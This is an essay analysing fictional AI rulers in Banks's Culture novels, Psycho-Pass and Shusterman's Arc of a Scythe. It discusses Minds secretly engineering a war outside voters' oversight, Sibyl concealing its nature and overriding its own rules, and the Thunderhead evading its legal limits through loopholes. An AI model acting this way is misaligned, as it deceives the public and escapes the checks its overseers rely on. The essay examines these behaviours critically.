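Looking after people takes the Minds very little effort, since a Hub can talk to everyone on an Orbital with plenty of attention to spare. They also seem to enjoy it. Banks told Conyers that humans give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) quotes a ship in *Excession* (1996) that considers getting to know its passengers a duty and says that this soon grows into fascination. Minds have favourites, write to them after they leave, and gossip with other ships about whose careers flourished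 and whose love affairs ended.

This affection is partly by design. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed new AIs, within limits that Banks calls "very broad". A new Mind has to want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and it has to find its own existence rewarding. Banks relies on these desires rather than on prohibitions, and he doesn't mention anything like Asimov's First Law. A Mind with these desires won't end up like the exhausted Multivac that asked to die, and it won't fill the galaxy with copies of itself, because it would find such a galaxy boring.

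Curiosity alone doesn't explain why the Minds are kind, since a curious machine might find war at least as interesting as peace. Banks offers an explanation in *Look to Windward*, where, as Fetlińska recounts, AIs usually keep something of the character of the species that first made them, because nobody sensible would build a superior intelligence that loathed its makers. Some civilisations tried to build "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, but these machines almost immediately chose to Sublime, or leave the material universe for good.

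Asimov's Susan Calvin assumed that only the Machines could know humanity's ultimate good. In Banks's universe, intelligence alone doesn't make a machine care about people, or even stay with them. Minds are kind because the people who made their ancestors were fairly kind, and each generation of designers has passed this on. People no longer control that process. If a later generation of Minds decided that fondness for humans was outdated, the Culture's human citizens might find out only after everyone else had.

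### Minds that turn out badly

A few new AIs turn out badly. Banks says they may choose to co-operate in their own redesign, accept a more limited role, or go into a restricted exile. UniComp's programmers give nobody that much choice, but a Culture AI that disagrees with its designers about what counts as a defect still can't carry on as before.

*The Player of Games* (1988) seems to show what life is like for a misfit drone. Mawhrin-Skel was built for Special Circumstances, Contact's secret-operations branch, which rejected it when its personality proved unsuitable. Bitter about this, it blackmails a famous game player, Gurgeh, to get its job back. On the last pages the narrator, another drone, reveals that it was Mawhrin-Skel all along and had been manipulating Gurgeh on behalf of Special Circumstances. Norman warns that this narrator isn't reliable. If it is telling the truth, the misfit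 was an agent in good standing, and Gurgeh was deceived by the people he might have gone to for help.

Minds mostly discipline one another through reputation, as humans do. Ships that behave strangely are called Eccentric, and the others usually leave them alone. In *Excession*, the ship *Grey Area* reads people's minds without their consent, which breaks the Culture's strongest taboo. The other ships despise it, avoid it and call it by an obscene nickname, but they don't take away its ability to read minds.

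### *Excession* and the Interesting Times Gang

In *Excession*, a perfectly black sphere, apparently older than the universe, appears near Culture space. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the response, though no referendum appointed them. Meanwhile the Affront, an expanding species that systematically tortures its subjects and mistreats its own females, seizes a store of Culture warships and uses them to claim the sphere.

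Members of the Gang have arranged this because they consider it a moral duty to end the Affront's cruelty and want an excuse for a war. They have tempted the Affront into starting one, and Kirkus Reviews (1996) describes the Affront as "suckered into" a war they can't possibly win. Every habitat had its own vote before the Idiran War, but this time a few Minds try to decide in advance by arranging events so that voters would see only an unprovoked theft.

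Minds can keep their plans secret even though almost all of the Culture's information is available to anyone who asks. According to a passage that Norman quotes from *The Player of Games*, whatever a Mind knows counts as part of its private thoughts. The taboo on reading minds therefore protects a Mind's plans for a war as much as a woman's memories of an old love affair, and nobody else can call a referendum on a plan that only the Minds who made it know about.

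Human voters would also struggle to keep up. One drone in the novel checks all its systems, scans its surroundings and thinks at length in 1.853 seconds. A referendum that took a week would last more than 300,000 times as long. The conspirators could argue that a public debate would have warned the Affront, and that the Affront's victims couldn't wait. Both points may be true, but Minds could use the same arguments to justify keeping almost any urgent plan from the voters.

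Other Minds grow suspicious of the conspirators and start to investigate. This is a form of oversight, and perhaps the only kind fast enough to work, but humans have little part in it. Fetlińska notes that the human characters are mostly unaware of the important events. The *Sleeper Service*, an Eccentric ship that turns out to have a fleet of 80,000 remote-controlled warships, agrees to help with the sphere only if Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to meet his former lover, Dajeil. The ship had encouraged their affair forty years earlier and blames itself for how it ended. When Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him, the ship's avatar protests that it brought him all this way.

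The sphere vanishes and the war soon stops. After talking to Genar-Hofoen, Dajeil decides to have the child she has carried in suspended pregnancy for forty years. She stays on the ship as it sets off for another galaxy. Genar-Hofoen gets a new body as his reward for taking part and becomes a member of the Affront, whose company he prefers to that of people in the Culture.

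## Are people free in the Culture?

Like Genar-Hofoen, Horza, the hero of Banks's earlier novel *Consider Phlebas* (1987), prefers another civilisation to the Culture. He belongs to a nearly extinct species of mimics and is fighting the Culture on behalf of the Idirans, a religious empire that is conquering its neighbours in the name of its God. Perosteck Balveda, a Culture agent, presses him to explain why an outsider would fight for such people.

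Horza believes that the people of the Culture have surrendered to their machines. LessWrong user conscious bob quotes Horza's prediction that the Minds will one day notice "how wasteful and inefficient" humans are. The Minds still look after everybody in novels set centuries later, so the prediction has failed so far. Horza could reply that people who couldn't stop the Minds from changing their attitude can no longer take back control, and nothing in the series refutes this. His alliance with the Idirans is harder to defend, since their subjects can't control their rulers either and have much less freedom in private life.

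The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), thinks Horza's real complaint is about meaning. The Idirans are fanatics, but they take their lives seriously, while the Culture makes a joke of everything, including the names of its warships.

### Contact and the need to be useful

In an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, Banks admits that the Culture has one desire it cannot satisfy at home, "the urge not to feel useless". Contact exists partly to satisfy that urge. Its ships and agents find other civilisations, study them and sometimes interfere in their history, openly or in secret. Contact is meant to interfere, whereas Captain Kirk has to set aside a rule to do so. Special Circumstances does the work that would embarrass everyone else, such as blackmail and assassination. Banks told Roberts that he first thought of the Culture as an employer for Zakalwe, a brilliant soldier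 in *Use of Weapons* (1990) whom he wanted on the side of the good guys.

Few citizens do this work themselves. Contact is small, and Banks writes that most people rarely meet one of its ships. Its good works let citizens feel "vicariously useful". He conceded to Roberts that at its worst the Culture resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers, though the Culture did not cause the poverty it relieves.

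In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that this can give anyone's life meaning. He points out that a Mind could do any agent's job better and faster, and that people who live only to rescue victims will have nothing to live for when the victims run out. Few people are indispensable even now, and a nurse whom the hospital could easily replace still helps her patients. Humans in Contact are less needed than nurses, because the Minds would carry on if every human there resigned, whereas patients would die if every nurse stayed at home. Noreen made much the same complaint about work under Multivac.

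### Does the Culture exist to spread itself?

Heath argues more broadly that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself". In the past, he says, a way of life usually spread because it helped a society to feed and defend itself. Societies under attack honoured warriors, and industrial ones honoured punctuality. In the Culture machines do this work, so customs no longer need to be useful, and the way of life that spreads is the one that appeals most to people. Citizens who can choose their sex, appearance and lifespan also have little basis for choosing one thing over another, and many settle on bringing the same freedom to everybody else. Contact gives them that purpose and makes converts at the same time.

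Beychae, a politician in *Use of Weapons*, partly agrees. He says the Culture's agents want other people to be like them, and he suspects they think machines should run every civilisation. Banks denies this in his essay, saying that Contact tries not to turn other societies into miniature Cultures, and that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration because doing so looks too much like colonialism.

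Heath would call this self-deception, which makes his theory hard to test, because almost any good deed by Contact also makes somebody a little more like the Culture. He compares the Culture to the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who absorb every species they meet. One of his readers objects that the comparison fits any society, since even the celibate Shakers tried to pass on their beliefs. Heath has good evidence that Contact spreads the Culture's values, but that doesn't show that spreading them is its only purpose, just as doctors who cure people also spread trust in medicine without that being their only purpose.

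Heath also underestimates how much private choices can matter to people. Dajeil's decision to have her child after forty years, for example, is more than a hobby. Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks' Universe*, sees the Culture as a serious attempt to imagine life after necessity, in which people still face sorrows that no machine can remove. Even if Heath were right that most choices in the Culture are empty, people could still be making them freely.

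### Sameness and the birth rate

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), the blogger Boris the Brave gives the series an "oppositional reading", which means interpreting it against its obvious meaning. He sets aside the Culture's good opinion of itself, looks at how its citizens behave, and finds them strangely alike. Even Gurgeh, the misfit hero of *The Player of Games*, shares nearly all his neighbours' values. When the Culture needs a sociopath, it has to recruit an outsider, although a temperament that occurs once in a billion people should turn up 30,000 times in a population of thirty trillion. Boris the Brave infers that somebody has adjusted the population, probably through its genes.

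Boris the Brave's most interesting evidence is the birth rate. By convention each person in the Culture gives birth to one child (nearly everyone can change sex), and the population grows slowly. Suppose a sect of 1,000 people ignored the convention, and each member and descendant bore four children. The sect would quadruple each generation and pass thirty trillion in the eighteenth, after 1,800 years if a generation lasted a century. The Culture is about nine thousand years old and no such sect has taken it over, so he concludes that something prevents this.

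Perhaps the sect's children leave. A reader of Heath's essay makes this point about a similar argument: a fertile group can take over only if it passes on its habits. If three out of four of the sect's children adopted the usual custom, it would never grow. Young people who leave a strict sect on Earth may lose their home and livelihood, but in the Culture they could get a new house by asking, so it is plausible that many would leave. The Minds could also decline to build the sect more Orbitals, as the Hub of Masaq' at first declined to build Latrey's cable cars. Banks leaves both explanations open.

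Banks comes closer to confirming the suspicion about genes. His essay mentions thousands of inherited alterations, most of them for health or pleasure, including glands that release drugs into the blood on command. He went further in 1996, when he told *Wired* that people in the Culture had altered their inheritance to make themselves "relatively sane and rational". The literary critic Alan Jacobs quotes the remark in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009). Banks says people changed themselves, whereas Boris the Brave suspects the Minds of changing them, but in either case a child born afterwards didn't choose the changes.

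The founders of Diaspar also altered their descendants, making them unable to think about going outside. People in the Culture have been altered too, but they still seem able to object to it. The Peace faction broke away rather than fight the Idirans, and Banks's essay allows for murderers and megalomaniacs, so the citizens aren't as uniform as Boris the Brave believes. One of Boris's readers cites the cable-car dispute in *Look to Windward* in reply, but that is a weaker example, because a government that wanted docile citizens would have no reason to stop them quarrelling about cable cars.

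### A language with a purpose

Jacobs finds a subtler influence in Marain, the language that Minds designed for the Culture. In *The Player of Games*, a drone watches Gurgeh's character change as he spends months speaking a foreign language, and he recovers some of his old outlook after speaking Marain again. Banks told Roberts that Marain contains "encouragements to think clearly and rationally", and so isn't neutral. The novels therefore depict a deliberate influence on private choice, which acts while people are still working out what they want.

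How much this limits people is less certain. Parents and schools also teach children to think in certain ways, usually without asking them. A Marain speaker can learn other languages, as Gurgeh does, and some people in the Culture don't speak Marain at all. Jacobs also suggests that the Minds' power is largely control over those who speak their language and "use their drugs". The claim about drugs is unconvincing, because people control their own drug glands.

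### "Nothing in the Culture is compulsory"

The quotation is Banks's own defence, and the novels largely support it as far as private life is concerned. People on Masaq' raft down a river of lava. Most have stored a copy of their personality so that the Culture can give them a new body if they die, but some have no copy and risk dying for good. Williamson's humanoids would have forbidden the rafting. Most citizens live for three and a half to four centuries and then die, but others choose immortality, have their minds copied into an AI, or sleep until something interesting happens.

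The Culture enforces its customs through manners, which can be hard to defy. Its people consider it bad manners to pretend that death isn't natural. Someone who wants to live for ten thousand years may do so, but others may include her less in their social lives.

Banks also describes a way for people to influence society without voting. If anyone can change sex, people will drift towards whichever sex has the better life, and the growing imbalance will show everyone that something is unfair. Similarly, if most people spent their days on drugs, the Culture would know that its reality needed improving.

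We could also apply this test to the Minds. Yudkowsky asks why humans in the Culture don't gradually grow into Minds, which he thinks is the obvious thing to want. If Minds have much better lives, and people can become AIs, we would expect many people to do it. Banks mentions only some who do, and they do it when they die. Perhaps most people prefer to be human. But they may also be unable to become anything as powerful as a Mind, or have learned not to want it, and in either case the test would not reveal the inequality.

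Leaving the Culture is a more familiar kind of protest. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović, 2023) quotes the narrator of Banks's story "A Gift from the Culture", who left partly from boredom and partly because Contact was "starting wars, assassinating" while trying to stop others from doing the same. The freedom to leave protects the people who use it, but it puts less pressure on the Minds than it would on rulers who needed their people, because the Minds lose only company.

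Damnjanović also notes that Contact gives restless citizens something to do, and compares this with Francis Fukuyama's remark that ambitious people from rich democracies find an outlet for their energies in poor and violent countries. Fukuyama wondered whether this was good for those countries. It may not be good for the Culture either, if the people most likely to challenge the Minds go to work for them instead, as the best rebels do for Wei in *This Perfect Day*.

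### Did Gurgeh choose?

*The Player of Games* (1988) tests Banks's defence on a man with every private freedom. Gurgeh, the Culture's most celebrated player of board games, is bored and would like to play for stakes, which is difficult in a society without money. Contact offers him a long journey but tells him little about it. While he is deciding, the drone Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him achieve a perfect win at one of his favourite games, which nobody in the Culture has done. He accepts, and the drone threatens to expose him as a cheat unless he takes Contact's offer and helps it get back into Special Circumstances.

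Gurgeh travels to Azad, an empire named after the game that holds it together. The game is so complex that it models the whole society, and players win every official post through it, including the throne. The rulers say the game is fair, but Abigail Nussbaum (2010), in *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks*, describes how the first-round draw never puts two women in the same group of ten, so that when a group includes a woman, the other nine players can gang up on her. When Gurgeh, a foreigner, keeps winning, officials try to kill him and then make him help fake reports that he has lost.

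Gurgeh comes close to losing one match and accepts this calmly. Then his companion, the drone Flere-Imsaho, shows him the capital's slums, where he sees starving people and a crowd watching a gang beat members of a minority. After that he plays better than ever. In the final against the Emperor, Nicosar, he realises that he has always arranged his pieces like the Culture, as a net with no obvious leader. On the Iain Banks website's page about *The Player of Games*, Banks explains that Gurgeh lets the Emperor's side overrun his own, knowing that the conquerors will adopt his values, as Rome's invaders adopted Rome's. This is very close to Heath's account of how the Culture wins.

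Nicosar goes mad, and the Empire collapses. According to TV Tropes' *The Player of Games*, this is partly because Special Circumstances' drone had told Nicosar that Gurgeh was unknowingly playing for the Culture, and that an invasion would follow if Gurgeh won. If the narrator's confession on the last pages is true, Flere-Imsaho, the drone that accompanied Gurgeh throughout the journey, was also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that had blackmailed him.

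Gurgeh freely chose to cheat. The drone tempted him, but he knew it was wrong and could have refused. He didn't freely choose to go to Azad, because he was blackmailed with the threat of disgrace, the Culture's main punishment. In Banks's first draft he went because he was bored, so the Gurgeh of the published novel might have gone without the blackmail, but it still took away his chance to change his mind.

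He played the matches himself. The visit to the slums was planned to steer him, but what he saw there was real, and he could judge it for himself. He chose how to play, but he didn't choose to bring down an empire, because nobody told him that his playing was meant to do that.

Gurgeh therefore keeps some control over his own life but has no say in the decision about Azad. He also can't hold Special Circumstances to account, because he never learns who blackmailed him. Boris the Brave diminishes even Gurgeh's triumph by calling Special Circumstances "a sham", since a Mind could build an artificial agent better than any human one. A humanoid opponent was useful for discrediting an empire built on a game, but a Mind's avatar can look human too, and Banks doesn't fully explain why an avatar wouldn't have worked.

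Near the end, Nicosar tells Gurgeh that life isn't fair. Gurgeh answers that people can choose to aim for fairness, and that the Culture has done so. Nussbaum rightly considers this a sincere statement of the Culture's creed, but Gurgeh makes it without knowing how the Culture has treated him.

### Interference by statistics

Contact chose its plan because it expected an invasion of Azad to kill many people and leave the survivors hating their liberators more than their old masters. Banks told Roberts that from the beginning the Culture "had to be able to prove" that its interference generally did good, and that the proof always involved statistics.

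*Look to Windward* (2000) is about an intervention by the Culture that fails. The Chelgrians have lived under a caste system for thousands of years. The Culture's Contact section secretly manipulates their politics until a low-caste politician reaches high office and starts to reform the caste system. The lower castes gain control of the military and take revenge. The podcaster Andy Johnson puts the deaths at four and a half billion in about fifty days, while Nussbaum (2013), in *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks*, gives five billion. The war ends only after the Culture admits what it did.

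A high success rate can't justify such risks by itself. Suppose 99 interventions out of 100 succeed and each saves ten million lives, for a total of 990 million. If the one failure kills five billion, it kills about five times as many people as the successes save. If each success saved 100 million, the total would be 9.9 billion, and the programme would save more people than it killed. Contact therefore needs to know how bad its worst failures could be, but it has the least experience with those cases. It must also estimate what would have happened if it hadn't intervened, and the Minds making that estimate are on the same side as those who did.

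When Roberts suggested that Chel showed a flaw in the whole approach, Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time. The Culture admits the mistake, adds it to the statistics, and takes fewer risks afterwards. That is better than refusing to learn, but the Chelgrians suffered the harm and never agreed to take part. Nussbaum thinks an intervention that goes wrong is too easy a case. She would rather ask whether the Culture has a right to interfere when everything goes to plan, as it does on Azad.

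Jacobs compares Special Circumstances with the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", who is kept in misery in a locked closet so that a whole city can be happy. At the end of *Look to Windward*, a Culture assassin tracks down one of the Chelgrians who plotted against the Culture, kills him with great cruelty, and stays for a while to look at the body. No one else is there to be frightened by the example, so Jacobs wonders whether something has gone wrong with the Minds who sent the assassin. He is guessing that they are sadistic, and he allows that Banks may have got carried away.

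Raven, in *cultural critique commencing* (2026), has begun rereading all of Banks's science fiction in the light of Jacobs's essay, and argues that readers must ignore a lot to see the Culture as a utopia worth aiming for. The comparison with Omelas is only partial, because the Culture's food, houses and long lives don't depend on anyone's suffering in the way that Omelas's happiness does. At most, its sense of purpose depends on having people elsewhere to help. But the narrator of "A Gift from the Culture" did leave the Culture, as some people leave Omelas.

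### Who answers for Chel?

The Chelgrian-Puen, a part of Chelgrian society that has Sublimed, run a heaven for the Chelgrian dead and decide who may enter. They won't admit the war dead until an equal number of people from the Culture have died. Conspirators send Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, to Masaq' Orbital to destroy its Hub, which would kill about a tenth of the inhabitants. Quilan wonders whether the inhabitants are to blame. Huyler, a dead general whose personality shares his head, asks whether he has heard even one of them suggest disbanding Contact.

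If Huyler is right, the citizens have a real share in the Culture's decisions and have chosen to leave Contact alone. If they are the pets that Boris the Brave describes, they had no influence over what happened on Chel, and killing them for it would be like killing a dog for its owner's crime. A critic can't easily blame them for Chel while also calling them powerless. They probably have limited influence, since anyone can propose a vote on Contact, but few people know about the secret operations they would need to vote on.

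Nussbaum thinks the Minds are less free than they look, because humans shaped their character and they exist to keep humans happy. They interfere in other societies to give those humans a sense of purpose, and then have to remember what they did much more vividly than any human could. The Hub of Masaq' was once the Mind of a warship in the Idiran War, in which it lost its twin. It discovers Quilan's plot early and stops the massacre, but it has been planning its own death for the same moment, and it and Quilan die together.

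Her reading fits the Idiran War well, because the Culture's people voted to fight it and Minds like this one did the killing. It fits Chel less well, since nothing in the novel shows that ordinary citizens asked for the caste system to be reformed. A Mind can also be devoted to people without obeying them, just as parents may arrange their whole lives around their children and still decide when they go to bed. The people of Masaq' voted repeatedly about a row of pylons, but, as Jacobs notes, the Hub makes sure before it dies that a successor of its own choosing will take care of the Orbital.

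## Scores and separated powers: Psycho-Pass and the Thunderhead

Two works of the 2010s describe societies that lock up or kill some of their members, who have almost nobody to appeal to. In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012–2013), a system named Sibyl chooses these people by scoring everyone. In Neal Shusterman's Arc of a Scythe trilogy (*Scythe*, 2016; *Thunderhead*, 2018; *The Toll*, 2019), an AI called the Thunderhead runs the world very well, but the law bars it from choosing who dies and leaves that choice to humans, some of whom enjoy it too much.

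### What the Crime Coefficient measures

*Psycho-Pass* begins in 2112, in a Japan that has cut itself off from a world at war. Scanners and drones all over the city read people's mental states as they pass. Each scan gives a Hue, a colour that shows how stressed someone is, and a Crime Coefficient, a number meant to measure their propensity to commit crimes (Siddiqui, 2026, *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*). The police carry guns called Dominators, which get the target's number from Sibyl and adjust to it. *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass* (Sanchez, 2018) lists the thresholds for these adjustments.

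| Crime Coefficient | What the Dominator does |
|---|---|
| 99 or below | Stays locked |
| 100 to 299 | Stuns the target, who then goes to a hospital or rehabilitation centre |
| 300 or above | Kills the target, whose body explodes |

A single point can therefore decide whether someone lives, and fear raises the number. In the first episode, a man whom Sibyl has judged dangerous decides that his future is settled and he may as well commit the crime. His victim is so frightened that her own coefficient rises until she becomes a target too. Akane Tsunemori, a new police inspector, saves her by stunning a colleague, Shinya Kogami, before he can fire. Tsunemori later learns to calm frightened people until the gun will only stun them.

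Unlike Multivac's forecasts, which concerned particular crimes, a Crime Coefficient describes only a person. Someone with a score of 150 can't show that he is innocent, because nobody has accused him of a specific crime.

Sibyl's predictions are as hard to test as Multivac's, and its record doesn't show when it has confined someone harmless. If it confines 1,000 people, of whom only 200 would ever have hurt anyone, the streets are just as safe as if all 1,000 had been dangerous. Its mistakes show up only when somebody with a good score kills. Siddiqui sees a related problem in real predictive policing, where the data often don't clearly separate arrests from offences. A district where the police already make many arrests can look more dangerous than it is, and so attract more police.

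### Jobs, partners and a pink jellyfish

Sibyl also assigns people careers that suit their abilities and temperament, and coordinates their love affairs and marriages. According to Cervelli's *Mindless happiness* (2025), Sibyl has abolished universities and banned the study of history, so few people know of any other way to live.

The same scans lead to very unequal lives. Tsunemori's results were so good that she could have chosen almost any career, and she worries whether she chose correctly. Shusei Kagari, who works under her, had a bad reading when he was five and spent most of his youth in isolation. He got out by becoming an Enforcer, one of the "latent criminals" whom the police use to hunt others. Another Enforcer, Yayoi Kunizuka, was a musician with Sibyl's approval until her involvement in music worsened her readings. Her keepers never let her play her guitar, although playing it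 might have helped. Kogami says that few people in the isolation facilities recover enough to go home.

For everyone else, life is comfortable. *Emancipation in postmodernity* (Nakamura, 2017) describes Tsunemori's holographic assistant, a cheerful pink creature like a fluffy jellyfish that announces her Hue each morning, counts her calories and forecasts the city's stress like the weather. The executive director, Katsuyuki Motohiro, said this Japan combined features of Google and Disneyland. The writer, Gen Urobuchi, wanted to put Philip K. Dick's world into animation, and the plot resembles Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), in which police use clairvoyants to arrest murderers in advance. In an interview that Cervelli quotes, Urobuchi said he had imagined a "world where peace is kept by not making people think". But he also said he wasn't simply criticising a controlled society, because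 in this one control does save people and make them happy.

Nakamura uses Psycho-Pass to argue against Ken Booth, a theorist of international relations who holds that security and emancipation are the same thing. Sibyl's citizens are secure from crime, poverty and worry, but Nakamura argues that this is only because Sibyl controls them. Booth has a fairly good reply, since he defines emancipation as freeing people from whatever stops them doing what they would freely choose, and by that definition Kunizuka is plainly not emancipated. Tsunemori's friends are a harder case for him, because they mostly want what Sibyl recommends but have never had much practice at wanting anything else.

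### The man Sibyl cannot score

Shogo Makishima arranges murders, commits some himself, and always has a low Crime Coefficient. The series calls people like him "criminally asymptomatic". When he holds Tsunemori's friend Yuki hostage, the Dominator stays locked. He offers Tsunemori an ordinary rifle and invites her to decide for herself to kill him. She has never had to make such a decision without Sibyl, and she fails to stop him from cutting Yuki's throat.

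Makishima says he wants to see the splendour of people's souls, meaning people acting on their own will. He has a point about Tsunemori's helplessness, but he makes it by killing a woman who also had a will. Kogami suspects that isolation made Makishima who he is. In a society where Sibyl's recognition makes someone count as a person, a man it can't read hardly counts as one.

Sibyl turns out to be a network of human brains taken from criminally asymptomatic people, some of whom did worse things than Makishima. It invites him to join, and he declines because he would rather be a player than an umpire. When Kagari discovers what Sibyl is, it overrides the Dominator's rules and kills him. It then tells Tsunemori the truth because it wants her to catch Makishima alive so it can add his brain to the network.

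Tsunemori is appalled that killers are judging everyone else. Sibyl answers that its members have since done enough good to balance the harm. This is a strange argument from a judge that imprisons children for crimes they haven't committed. Kagari might also have done a great deal of good if Sibyl had given him the chance.

Like UniComp, Sibyl conceals human rulers behind a machine that everyone thinks is impartial. Sanchez describes these rulers as people who have deluded themselves into believing they are an infallible machine. But they aren't entirely deluded about their power, since they know to hide what they are.

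### Why Akane Tsunemori keeps the secret

Tsunemori calls Sibyl a monster, but she goes on working for it and tells the public nothing. She has several reasons, the first being that she accepts her society can't survive without it. She has seen the violence that breaks out when Sibyl can't enforce its law, and exposing it might get many innocent people killed.

Tsunemori also thinks their happiness is worth protecting. In a scene that Sanchez analyses closely, Tsunemori imagines talking to her dead friends. Yuki asks whether her happiness was real, and Tsunemori answers that Yuki could have kept looking for it as long as she was alive. Tsunemori decides that Makishima had no right to judge the value of a happiness he had never felt.

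Her last reason is that she believes people protect the law. She tells Kogami this when he asks why she obeys a law that can neither judge a criminal nor protect anyone, and says the law is made of everything people have felt in trying to live decently. She therefore opposes his plan to kill Makishima, but he carries it out anyway. She expects people to find a better system eventually, and tells Sibyl that someone will come to its room one day and turn off the power.

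Sibyl needs Tsunemori's co-operation, so she can demand things in return. Cervelli admires this position. Makishima tries to destroy the system and Kogami abandons it, but Tsunemori stays close enough to watch it while refusing to let it think for her.

Sanchez objects that the life Tsunemori protects is largely her own. People with clear Hues and good jobs would suffer most if Sibyl fell, while those who suffer while it survives are in cells or living in ruined buildings. Nobody asks Kunizuka's former neighbours in the isolation ward how much disorder they would risk to get out. Tsunemori could rightly answer that riots often hurt the poor most, but she is judging that risk for people who have never been allowed to judge it themselves.

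Tsunemori is counting on people to outgrow Sibyl, but they can hardly decide to do so while her secrecy lets them believe it is an impartial computer. Her superior Kasei has already defended keeping the public ignorant. When Inspector Nobuchika Ginoza reports a flaw in the system, Kasei tells him that public trust in its perfection matters more than perfection itself, and he agrees to submit a different report. Kasei wants this ignorance to be permanent. Tsunemori wants it to last only until people are ready, but she sets no date and has no plan for preparing them, so for now her policy is the same as Kasei's.

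Tsunemori could have made a better bargain by using her influence to make Sibyl less necessary. She could have asked for the courts to reopen, or for schools to teach history again, and told the public the truth about Sibyl once they had other institutions to rely on. Sibyl might have refused, or it might have agreed too readily, since it treats opposition as a way to improve itself. In the 2015 film it has begun to rule abroad, and Sanchez notes that it uses Tsunemori's own challenge about democracy to justify this.

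### Can Sibyl judge itself?

The second season (2014) comes closer to holding Sibyl to account. Surgeons saved Kirito Kamui after a plane crash by rebuilding his body with parts from many other people, and the scanners can't read him because they score only individuals. He argues that Sibyl, which is also made of many people, has exempted itself from its own law.

Sibyl can judge Kamui only if it learns to score groups, but then it must also score itself, a group that includes murderers. With Tsunemori's help, Kamui gets a Dominator pointed at Sibyl. Sibyl accepts the new kind of judgment and purges some of its members. The same change makes Kamui a legitimate target, and a Dominator kills him.

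Sibyl is somewhat better afterwards and has conceded that its law applies to its rulers, but it still chose which of its members to remove. Siddiqui points out that ordinary citizens have no role in any of this, and most never learn that it happened. By the 2023 film *Psycho-Pass: Providence*, Sibyl is preparing to extend the collective scores that Kamui argued for as a way to judge the rulers to whole communities, to estimate how likely they are to cause conflict.

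### The Thunderhead and the scythes

Shusterman started from the opposite assumption. He told Cybils' *Interview with Neal Shusterman* that, after years of dystopias for teenagers, he wondered what would follow from "a truly perfect world". The Thunderhead, which grew out of today's computing cloud, has ended war, poverty and disease. Doctors can revive almost anyone who dies, and people can reset their bodies to a younger age. The Thunderhead gives everyone an income. Machines could do the work, but it finds jobs for people who want them because it thinks people need an "illusion of purpose". Shusterman told Publishers Weekly's *Four Questions for Neal Shusterman* that he had been reading about automated trains that still carry conductors.

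Babies are still being born, so some people have to die for good. The Thunderhead won't choose them, because it believes that only humans should have the power to end human lives. An order of scythes chooses and kills them instead, and calls this "gleaning". The scythes are supposed to be compassionate and impartial. Shusterman modelled them loosely on the Jedi of *Star Wars*.

The law completely separates the Thunderhead from the scythedom. The reading guide from the novel's publisher, Simon & Schuster, quotes the Thunderhead as saying that it may take no action against the scythes and that "the scythedom rules itself, for better or worse". The Thunderhead can't even comment on what they do. Its cameras watch them in every street, but it can't use the recordings against a scythe who kills someone unfairly.

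Such a limit prevents a machine that already controls food, medicine and the police from gaining total power by also deciding who dies. People who came to distrust the machine would at least know that it could not lawfully kill them for saying so.

The Thunderhead and the scythes can't correct each other at all, whereas in most constitutions each branch can usually obstruct the others. American courts can strike down laws, for example, and Congress can remove judges. The separation between the Thunderhead and the scythes prevents either from taking over the other's work, but it also leaves the scythes with no supervisors except other scythes.

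### Keeping the law and getting round it

The Thunderhead never breaks this rule but looks for gaps in it. In *Scythe*, the apprentice Citra Terranova jumps from a building and is temporarily dead. The ban apparently covers only the living, so the Thunderhead speaks to her while she is dead and gives her a name that helps her solve a mystery.

In *Thunderhead*, the AI learns of a plot to kill Terranova, who is now a scythe. It can't protect her itself, so it arranges for Greyson Tolliver, a young man who adores it, to save her. He does, and becomes "unsavory", the Thunderhead's usual sanction for people who misbehave. The punishment is mainly silence, so the Thunderhead will no longer answer Tolliver, who has talked to it all his life. His new status does help him get close to the plotters.

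Bookishelf's *Thunderhead by Neal Shusterman* describes a scene in which Tolliver begs the Thunderhead for a sign. The rules forbid it to speak to him but don't cover the power supply, so it switches off every light in the city for 1.3 seconds, which Tolliver misses because his eyes are shut.

This is touching, as Shusterman intends, but also a little alarming. A government that obeys the wording of a rule while working against its purpose is hard to restrain, and the Thunderhead is far better at finding gaps than any human lawyer could be at closing them. Its motives are good here, since it is trying to stop a murder, but a worse machine could use the same gaps.

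Some people don't mind being unsavory. The Thunderhead believes that some have an "innate need to defy something", and it caters for them. According to Bookishelf, the Thunderhead deliberately makes the Office of Unsavory Affairs slow, with queues and pointless interviews, so that rebels have a system worth despising. This goes further than Multivac, which tolerated its critics because talk was harmless. The Thunderhead gives rebels a grievance, which may keep them from looking for a real one.

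### When the scythes turn corrupt

People in *Thunderhead* have real grievances against the scythes. As the novel opens, Scythe Brahms has just killed a young woman in Omaha because a friend wanted to be rid of her. Scythe Robert Goddard, who stages mass killings, teaches that scythes ought to enjoy their work. Rowan Damisch, a failed apprentice, responds by hunting corrupt scythes and burning their bodies so that nobody can revive them. The Thunderhead doesn't send police to stop him, either.

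When Goddard, whose head is now on another man's body, runs for high office among the scythes, Terranova brings a legal challenge to his candidacy. Plugged In's *Thunderhead* gives the argument that a head is less than 7% of a person, so most of this Goddard has never trained as a scythe. The scythes' world council, which meets on an artificial island, rules against Goddard, and he sinks the island with the council on it.

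Goddard had killed crowds of people for pleasure, but the best case available against him under the scythes' law was Terranova's ingenious argument about his training.

The Thunderhead can only watch, and Machine Vision's *Arc of a Scythe series* quotes its complaint that its eyes never close while humankind "slowly weaves the rope it will use to hang itself". It then screams through every speaker on Earth and marks everyone except Tolliver unsavory. In *The Toll*, people desperate to hear from the Thunderhead again flock to the Tonists, a religious group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Neal Shusterman blurs the line between ‘real’ and digital life* notes that the Thunderhead can't prevent the violence that follows between the Tonists and the scythes.

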